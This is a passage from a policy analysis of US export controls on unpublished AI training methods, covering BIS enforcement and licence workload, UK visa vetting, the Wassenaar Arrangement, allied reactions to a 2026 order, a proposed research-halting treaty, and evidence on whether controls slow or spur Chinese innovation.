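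In all three cases someone at the employer noticed a problem, and investigators could then find files, emails or a licence application. BIS encourages companies to report violations by treating deliberate failure to disclose a significant one as a reason for a harsher penalty, and by giving credit to companies that report violations by others. By 2023 it had also assigned an agent to each of 29 universities (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*). An AI lab keeps logs of who opened which code, so this approach could detect the transfer of a complete training pipeline, but it would seldom catch someone who passed on the Chinchilla result in a sentence.

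### What a control can do without catching conversations

Large employers tend to obey rules even when no one is monitoring them. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 letter within hours. A lab with thousands of staff could hardly sell a listed method to a Chinese company in secret, because its lawyers, accountants and engineers would know about the deal. As long as a few big companies hold the best methods, a control could stop most open sales and formal partnerships with very little investigation.

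Fines are a weak deterrent. The maximum per violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Nobody pays for an explanation between colleagues, so the $374,000 figure would apply, and that is a trivial sum for a leading AI lab. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has called the penalties too low to deter, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. An engineer has more to fear, because a wilful violation can lead to prison. But that threat works best on people who want to stay in the United States or come back, and much less well on someone who has already moved to Beijing for good.

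A control can be worth having even if it only delays a leak. For example, a Chinese lab without the secret data order that cuts training compute by 30% needs about 43% more compute for each model than a lab that has it. If the rule keeps the method from the Chinese lab for six months, the lab has to use the extra compute or train weaker models during that time, unless it finds the method itself.

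Prosecutors would also get a charge that is easier to prove than theft. They would have to show that the method was on the control list and was transferred without a required licence, but not that its owner had taken precautions to protect it or that it had commercial value. To send someone to prison, they must also prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, but BIS can fine someone without proving that. Neither penalty would require proof of a link to a foreign government, which prosecutors failed to establish against Linwei Ding.

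Making violations easier to charge does not produce evidence that a conversation happened, and it makes honest mistakes easier to punish. If lawyers can't agree on whether an entry covers a method, an engineer who guesses incorrectly may have done nothing most people would consider wrong.

### Vetting people in Britain

Britain screens many foreign researchers before they arrive, which avoids having to monitor their conversations later. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), begun in 2007, foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects, including AI, need a certificate from the Foreign Office to get a visa. In 2021 the government extended the scheme to researchers. Applicants describe their background and what they plan to study. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt.

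The Foreign Office refused 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016, according to figures obtained by the *Guardian*. The extension to researchers explains part of the rise, and a tougher policy towards China probably explains much of the rest. BIS's three refusals in 2020 are far fewer than Britain's 128, but the two systems count different things. An American employer can decide not to apply, whereas a student who needs an ATAS certificate has to ask for one.

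ATAS also spares officials from describing each technique, since they judge a person and a research plan. This suits a fast-moving field better than a control list does. But officials must guess what applicants will do with knowledge they don't yet have, and a wrong guess can stop an applicant from starting a career at a British university. The number of refusals doesn't show how many leaks the scheme prevented. The scheme also doesn't monitor what certificate holders tell friends at home five years later.

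### Looking for the method in use

Inspectors could look for use of the method instead of trying to catch its transfer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to halt research on more capable AI. Some would also help enforce a national secrecy law or export control.

Scher acknowledges that detection is difficult. Algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and testing a new one may take little equipment. He cites an analysis of the techniques behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of the techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Most people don't own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

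Large training runs are easier to find. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so a lab needs far more chips to confirm that a technique works, and it needs them again to train a leading model. Scher suggests that inspectors, helped by AI tools, could review the code of every run on a monitored cluster and look for unauthorised methods. This is one of his most useful ideas for controlling techniques, because it would work whether the method arrived by email, by theft or in someone's head. But the inspectors need access to the data centre. China might grant that under a treaty that bound both sides, but it would have no reason to do so to help the United States enforce its own export controls.

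Whistleblowers are a more practical option inside American labs. Scher points to the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A colleague who hears about an illegal transfer is much more likely than a federal agent to know that it matters. But BIS's current fines are so low that a share of one would rarely be worth risking a job.

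Scher also expects a ban to discourage most people without much policing. He guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A licence rule would deter less, because it leaves the research legal and forbids only some ways of sharing it. Plenty of people would still have the knowledge and a reason to sell it.

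### How many licences AI methods would add

The workload from listing AI training methods would depend mostly on how broadly BIS wrote the rule. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier AI, within a range from thousands to tens of millions. The other inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how much the workload could vary. The workload estimate covers only foreign staff in the United States, not sales or partnerships abroad.

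| | Narrow rule | Middle case | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US who work with listed methods | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who are neither citizens nor permanent residents | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of those whose country requires a licence | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Applications per person in the first year | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total applications** | **180** | **1,200** | **19,200** |
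| Compared with all BIS applications in 2025 | 0.6% | 4% | 63% |

The first two columns assume that BIS requires licences for China and a few other countries. The third assumes that BIS requires them for most of the world and that staff need a second licence when they move to another listed method.

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or roughly 140 for each of the 218 licensing positions that GAO counted a year earlier. At that rate, the middle case would require about nine more people and the broad rule about 137. AI cases would probably take longer than average, because reviewers would have to understand an unpublished method and judge what a particular engineer might do with it. If each took three times as long, the middle case would require about 26 more people. BIS has asked Congress for 38 more engineers and technical experts to cover all the technologies it controls.

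BIS could therefore handle a narrow rule, but a broad one would overwhelm it. Even under a narrow rule, labs would lose time finding out whether it covered them. A company that is unsure whether an item is on the control list can ask BIS for a ruling, which took an average of 201 days in fiscal year 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is not much longer.

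## Will other countries adopt the same controls?

An American licence rule would not stop a lab in Paris from selling a method to a company in Shanghai. Suppose BIS listed the secret ordering of training data that saves 30% of training compute, and a French lab had discovered it too. The American lab would lose the sale, the Chinese company would get the method anyway, and researchers who disliked the rule could move to France. One country's control works only while no one outside its own labs knows the method, or while everyone else who knows it also keeps it from the rival.

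The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The share of research done elsewhere is harder to establish. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 59 came from outside China, but those include American papers. Research is probably more spread out than computing power, since many techniques take only a few chips to develop. DeepMind, which published the Chinchilla result, has its headquarters in London, and smaller labs include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana in Japan.

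### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already have a forum for agreeing on common controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep common lists of arms and dual-use items. It was founded in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its 42 members include the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and most EU countries, but not China.

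A new entry goes through four steps:

1. A member government drafts the entry and sends it to the others.
2. Technical specialists from the member governments work on the wording in an Experts Group.
3. The members adopt the entry at their annual meeting in Vienna, usually in December, if none of them objects.
4. Each government writes the entry into its own law and decides for itself which licences to grant.

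The common lists exempt technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", much as American rules do. But Wassenaar defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A project to cut the cost of training a model has a practical aim, so it would probably not qualify. Its results would become exempt only when the researchers made them public.

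Russia can block any addition to the list because every member must agree. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto has kept several items off the list. Russia has also held up new members. According to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Montenegro has met all the conditions and still cannot join.

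Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on less contentious items. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic materials, and mentions no AI techniques. Proposing controls on a secret training method would be especially awkward, because the proposal would have to describe the method to Russian officials.

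### The entry on intrusion software

Wassenaar's members once agreed to control a kind of software know-how, and then spent years correcting the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that Britain and France persuaded them in 2013 to add an entry on "intrusion software", or programs that get past a device's defences. The main targets were commercial spying tools such as FinFisher, which repressive governments could use against journalists and dissidents.

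The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. If a researcher in Berlin discovers a flaw in an American company's program and writes a short piece of code to prove it, the code and the explanation might both count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might then need a licence to warn the company. Just Security doubted that governments could write rules that covered FinFisher without also covering information about vulnerabilities and even ordinary automatic updates.

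Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who later advised the American negotiators, called the aim "noble" but warned in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump* of "the inability for defenders to exchange important information". Attackers were unlikely to apply for licences, so the burden would fall mostly on defenders.

The other members put the entry into their national rules, but the United States at first did not. BIS proposed a rule in May 2015 and received 264 public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It withdrew the proposal after fierce opposition. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised in March 2016 to seek the removal of the controls, but that December the other 40 members refused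 even to narrow the wording. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The US version did not take effect until March 2022.

The consensus rule made the mistake hard to correct, because members content with the entry could block any change. The exemptions came four years after the original text. An equally flawed entry on a training method would probably be obsolete before anyone fixed it.

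The episode offers supporters of controls some encouragement, because dozens of governments agreed to restrict a technique, and the entry survived after its drafters listened to the people who used that technique. But the entry covered a specific harmful use. Controls on 3D printing followed a similar pattern. Viski and colleagues report that Wassenaar members agreed to control certain printing equipment for making turbine blades, while broader proposals on 3D printers failed in the separate groups for missile and nuclear technology. An entry on training models to attack software would therefore have a better chance of adoption than one on training models cheaply.

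### Matching controls without Russia

Governments that can't get Russia to agree to control an item have begun to control it at the same time under their own laws. Officials call this "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR (2024) reported that American and European officials had discussed either expelling Russia or working without it.

Spain restricted exports of quantum computers in 2023, and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment. Britain, Canada and Japan added quantum computers and advanced chip technology to their national export control lists in 2024. The United States followed in September 2024 with controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and related know-how.

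BIS also gave other countries a reason to adopt the same controls. Under a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, an American company can send one of these items without a licence to a country that BIS recognises as having an equivalent control on that item. BIS decides item by item, so a country may qualify for quantum computers but not for chipmaking equipment.

In September 2025, the European Commission added items including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced chips to the export control list that applies in all EU member states. According to Holland High Tech, this was the first time since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that the Commission had updated the list without international consensus. The Commission argued that one European list would be clearer and fairer to companies than a different list in each country.

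None of these common additions covers AI training methods. But the 2024 controls do include one kind of know-how, the technology for making chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Several governments were therefore able to agree to control a technique. They had an easier task than the drafters of an AI entry would, because an engineer can see under a microscope whether a chip has such transistors, but can seldom tell from a chatbot what order its developer put the training data in. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* notes that negotiators need a clear and objective description of an item before they can list it.

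About ten governments could cover most of the leading labs outside China. The licence exception for countries that adopt the same control would be more useful for AI methods than for machines, because a lab with offices in San Francisco and London may exchange unpublished code between them every day. If Britain adopted the control, the American office could keep sending code to London without a licence. British engineers in California could also receive code without one, if BIS wrote the exception to cover deemed exports.

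The governments would also have to agree on what the controls are for. Viski and colleagues observe that export controls were traditionally meant to keep weapons out of dangerous hands, whereas recent American policy seems to be more about keeping a technological edge. They expect that adding AI technologies to control lists for economic advantage would be ineffective in most cases and could make malicious uses harder to limit. A French minister might gladly help keep hacking methods from Russia but see little reason to protect an American company's lead over the French company Mistral.

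### How allies reacted to the June 2026 order

The American order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, quoted Carney as saying that "it is never a good idea to have one option". He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify its suppliers.

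President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). But he also said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, and that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. He asked the democracies' security agencies to cooperate, and promised more money for French AI in case they did not.

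The European Commission also accepted that governments might need to restrict dangerous models, but it objected that the United States had treated Europe like everyone else. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The EU had been about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

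Trump refused Britain's request for an exemption, but the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

These reactions suggest that allies would consider joining a control that kept them inside the group and would resist one that treated them as a risk. The reactions are only indirect evidence about a control on unpublished methods, because that control would require governments with their own AI labs to stop those labs from selling methods to China. The trusted partners scheme concerned access to models and did not require this.

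Allies also have bargaining power. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that Britain has much of the world's capacity for testing AI models. Washington would probably have to offer guaranteed access in return for matching controls. The article also notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule favoured western European countries over many eastern ones, which would be a poor basis for asking the EU to adopt a single control.

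If Washington handles the controls badly, more countries may end up with people who know the best methods. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. If the same distrust leads a country to train its own frontier models, it will discover techniques that no American rule covers.

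### A treaty to restrict research everywhere

Matching controls among allies would not bind China, and they would leave each country's own labs free to use what they know. MIRI, the institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, has drafted a much broader treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. They want every country to join.

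The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The treaty would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized runs that were still allowed.

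Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. First, better methods would steadily undermine the limits on training. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without telling anyone. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. Second, a breakthrough could undermine the limits suddenly. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

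The first argument is persuasive even to people who don't share MIRI's fear of extinction, but whether a ban on research is justified depends much more on that fear. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government should accept such a risk. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that safety researchers need more capable models to study, would expect a ban to sacrifice decades of medical and scientific progress for little benefit.

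The proposal also has practical problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might reveal its secrets to China, and that neither government is currently worried enough to sign. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose pressuring countries outside the treaty with export controls and sanctions, and disrupting their AI projects if necessary. A government that doubted the danger might see this as two superpowers protecting their position.

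Inspectors would have trouble finding secret research. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but Scher notes that none has ever used this right. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. A government could copy these systems easily and hide them better than it could hide a team of well-known scientists. However, monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

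Critics also worry about giving governments the power to track researchers and decide what they may study. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligent system, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight to prevent abuse. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithmic research would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

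Scher and colleagues propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building between governments. The United States and China could take those first steps without agreeing to ban any research, and would learn something about whether each could check the other's promises.

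## Do controls slow the targeted country or push it to innovate?

Even if every ally joined an American control, a Chinese lab could still discover the secret method independently. Advocates expect controls to delay that discovery and make it more expensive. Critics expect them to speed up the target's own research as well. When foreigners stop selling something, local suppliers gain customers, governments offer subsidies, and managers assign good people to develop a replacement. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Beijing has responded to the chip controls with massive public investment and government purchasing rules. It concludes that the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term but make its push for self-reliance more urgent.

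Both effects may be weaker for ideas than for goods. The delay should be shorter because a lab has to rediscover a training method only once, whereas a country replacing an advanced chip needs factories and has to manufacture every copy. The push to innovate may be weaker because, while a company that can't buy a chip knows exactly what it is missing, a lab in Shanghai may not know that a lab in San Francisco has found a better order for its training data. The Shanghai lab then has no special reason to look for one, and no local supplier can win business by offering it.

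### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The best evidence on losing access to knowledge comes from the First World War. Scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, as journals arrived late and organisers cancelled conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) follows 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compares those whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy side with those whose fields had relied on leading research from their own country.

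Before the First World War, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited came from Germany and its wartime allies, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output in top journals fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. The gap between scientists who had relied on enemy research and those who had not still existed in 1930.

Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war as usual, so they probably stopped citing newer work because they hadn't seen it, not out of hostility. The results also held when the researchers excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

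Two findings support controlling only the most valuable methods. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more output, in absolute terms, than the rest. But the war cut off published work, which American export rules don't cover, and it held back science on both sides. The study also counted papers, so it doesn't measure how long a cut-off scientist took to rediscover a particular result.

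China may be better placed to rediscover knowledge than American biochemists were in 1914. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million earlier papers. In 2000, 32% of the matched phrases appeared in American papers and 1% in Chinese ones. By 2025, the American share fell to 17% and the Chinese share rose to 26%. China also led in AI, though the United States kept a small lead in high-performance computing, biotechnology and quantum technology.

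Many of the older ideas in these patents came from the United States, but among phrases less than ten years old, 46% first appeared in China and only 12% in the United States. A phrase shared by a patent and a paper doesn't prove that the inventor read the paper, and secret training methods don't appear in papers. The study is therefore better evidence that China has many capable researchers than that its AI labs have nothing to learn from American ones.

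American companies also seem to be taking fewer inventions to China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 40% in fields under US technology restrictions, compared with other fields. Applications from other countries and from Chinese inventors did not fall significantly.

### Chinese companies under export controls

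The clearest evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from controls on physical goods. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, but officials removed 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 18 removed categories as a comparison group. Its sample consists of 10,382 Chinese firms that had imported goods on the original list before the rule.

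Firms that had bought the restricted goods imported 89.5% less of them from the United States. They found only some of what they needed elsewhere, and their total imports of these goods fell by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents, though from a very low starting point.

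Trying harder didn't necessarily leave these firms better off, since their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size and past research, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found that placing Chinese firms on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, cut their patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. It identified 182 listed firms with patents and compared those listed from 2013 onwards with unlisted firms that had similar patent records.

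The whole decline in patenting came from listed firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Other listed firms, if anything, patented more. This finding is more relevant to algorithmic knowledge than the 2007 rule is, because a Chinese firm that stops working with an inventor in California loses advice it can't order from another supplier. Firms with American partners may have differed in other ways, but Cao and colleagues also found that listed firms cut back their American collaborations. The firms with the most valuable patents before listing lost less, which suggests that the leading Chinese AI labs might cope better than most.

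Other studies of the Entity List found that it encouraged innovation. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* examined manufacturers traded on China's stock markets and found that those put on the Entity List increased their research spending, relative to their size, by 16.58% the following year, partly because of government subsidies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the World Bank's result, because a firm that has lost its best collaborators can spend more on research and still invent less. But *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reviews some studies that also found more patents after firms were put on the list, so the research does disagree about the effect on innovation.

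Albertson and his co-authors at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, measured the financial damage using data from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced firms' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but it did not significantly affect their solvency. They couldn't see whether listed firms had moved business to new companies that weren't on the list, in which case the real losses would be smaller.

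*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a CSIS study sometimes cited in this debate, covers thirty American and allied semiconductor companies, some of which lost Chinese customers. It compares their research spending in the two years before and after the controls of October 2022. Spending rose by 68% at the companies affected by the controls and by 27% at the others. The affected companies were also the ones selling into the AI boom, which probably explains much of the difference. The study suggests that chip controls did little harm to research at the sellers, but it did not measure China's response. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, mentions the study straight after describing how Chinese firms adapted to the controls, so a reader could easily assume that the thirty companies are Chinese.

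### Satellites and satellite navigation

In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. By one widely quoted estimate, American manufacturers' share of the world market fell from about 83% before the change to about 50% in the years after. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without restricted American parts, and China launched one of them in 2007. A slump in the telecoms industry and better European products also hurt American sales, so the rules explain only part of the decline. In 2013 Congress let the president relax the rules. They had mainly benefited an ally that already knew how to build satellites, and critics of the 1990s encryption controls had predicted a similar result for software.

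American control of GPS had slower effects. Until 2000, the United States deliberately added an error to the civilian signal that could put a user off by as much as 100 metres. Engineers found a way round this within a few years. A ground station that knows its exact position can measure the error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard itself ran a network of such stations that brought the error below 10 metres. But this method still depended on American satellites. Becoming independent of them took China two decades because it had to build and launch dozens of its own. It launched the first satellite of its BeiDou system in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Europe's Galileo began offering services in 2016.

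### Chinese AI since the chip controls

Chinese developers say the chip shortage has held them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) cites similar statements from Chinese founders as evidence that the controls work. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

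The shortage also gave these companies a strong reason to economise, and they published many of the methods they developed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls by slowing the connection between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that made each chip calculate and exchange data at the same time, so the slow connection wasted less time. They also used less precise numbers for many calculations, which speeds up training.

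An earlier DeepSeek model, V2, introduced a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93% less memory for this data than the company's previous large model. In 2024, an American researcher, Keller Jordan, published Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot improved Muon for use in large models and reported that it needed only about half the compute of the standard method. Moonshot published the result, so American labs could use it too.

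Only some of this work is clearly a response to the controls. DeepSeek had to deal with the H800's slow connection because of an American rule. But every company that serves millions of users wants to save memory. V3 also relied on an older technique, developed largely at Google, that uses only part of the model for each word.

A well-known comparison of training costs exaggerates how much the controls pushed DeepSeek to innovate. Abiri contrasts about $6 million for DeepSeek with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but notes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. The $6 million covers only V3's final training run, and the $100 million is the usual figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training 28 months before V3 came out. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would have fallen about elevenfold in that time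 anyway. Cheaper computing could account for much of the remaining difference. DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but the lower cost doesn't show that scarcity made the company progress faster than the rest of the field.

V3 is also a poor test of a complete cut-off. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and FDD says DeepSeek's flagship models depended on Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad.

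### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of China's AI gap with the United States vary. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford figures that Abiri quotes. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, using another measure, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

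The gap is larger on harder tests. In July, British and American government researchers had leading models try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. The researchers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

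By early December the gap between American and Chinese models was growing. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. The gap widened partly because a new version of the index gave more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks for AI agents. But in little more than a month the best American score also rose by 7 points, while the best Chinese score rose by 1. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

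Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task. If scarcity had given Chinese labs a lasting lead in efficiency, their models should have cost less for the same quality.

The controls may have caused the recent widening of the gap between American and Chinese labs, since the Chinese labs' older chips become less useful each year. But American labs also have far more money and now use their own models for much of their research. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has at least 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, which reflects American spending as well as Chinese shortages. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Beijing set up a large state fund for the chip industry in 2014,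 so it would have subsidised Chinese chips in any case, though perhaps less urgently.

### From goods to ideas

A control on unpublished methods would change less for Chinese labs than the chip controls did, because American labs rarely sell them such methods. Chinese labs are more likely to learn the methods from former employees, collaborators and friends. The World Bank's findings on American co-inventors are therefore a better guide than the 2007 rule on goods, and they suggest that losing these contacts hurts. But many of the contacts the World Bank studied were open collaborations on patents, which a government can discourage more easily than private conversations.

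Even a control that worked perfectly might not delay a rival for long. The secret data order, for example, saves 30% of training compute. If training efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress yields the same saving in about four months. A Chinese lab without the method would be behind by roughly that much until it found the method or something as good. A government that kept dozens of such methods secret at once could delay a rival much longer.

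The push to innovate could last longer than the delay. A Chinese lab that hired a hundred more researchers in response to a control would still have them after rediscovering the method. The firms that lost American goods in 2007 also increased their patents in unrelated fields, by 41.6%. But Chinese AI labs already have strong reasons to look for better methods, because they are short of chips and compete fiercely with one another. A control on secrets they don't know about would probably add little to that effort, and unlike the chip controls, it would not create a market for Chinese suppliers.

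Provoking innovation is less of a concern when controls are meant to prevent misuse. The firms in these studies had engineers, money and often government support. A terrorist group that can't get a dangerous method is unlikely to start its own research program, though it could still benefit if a Chinese lab rediscovered the method and published it.
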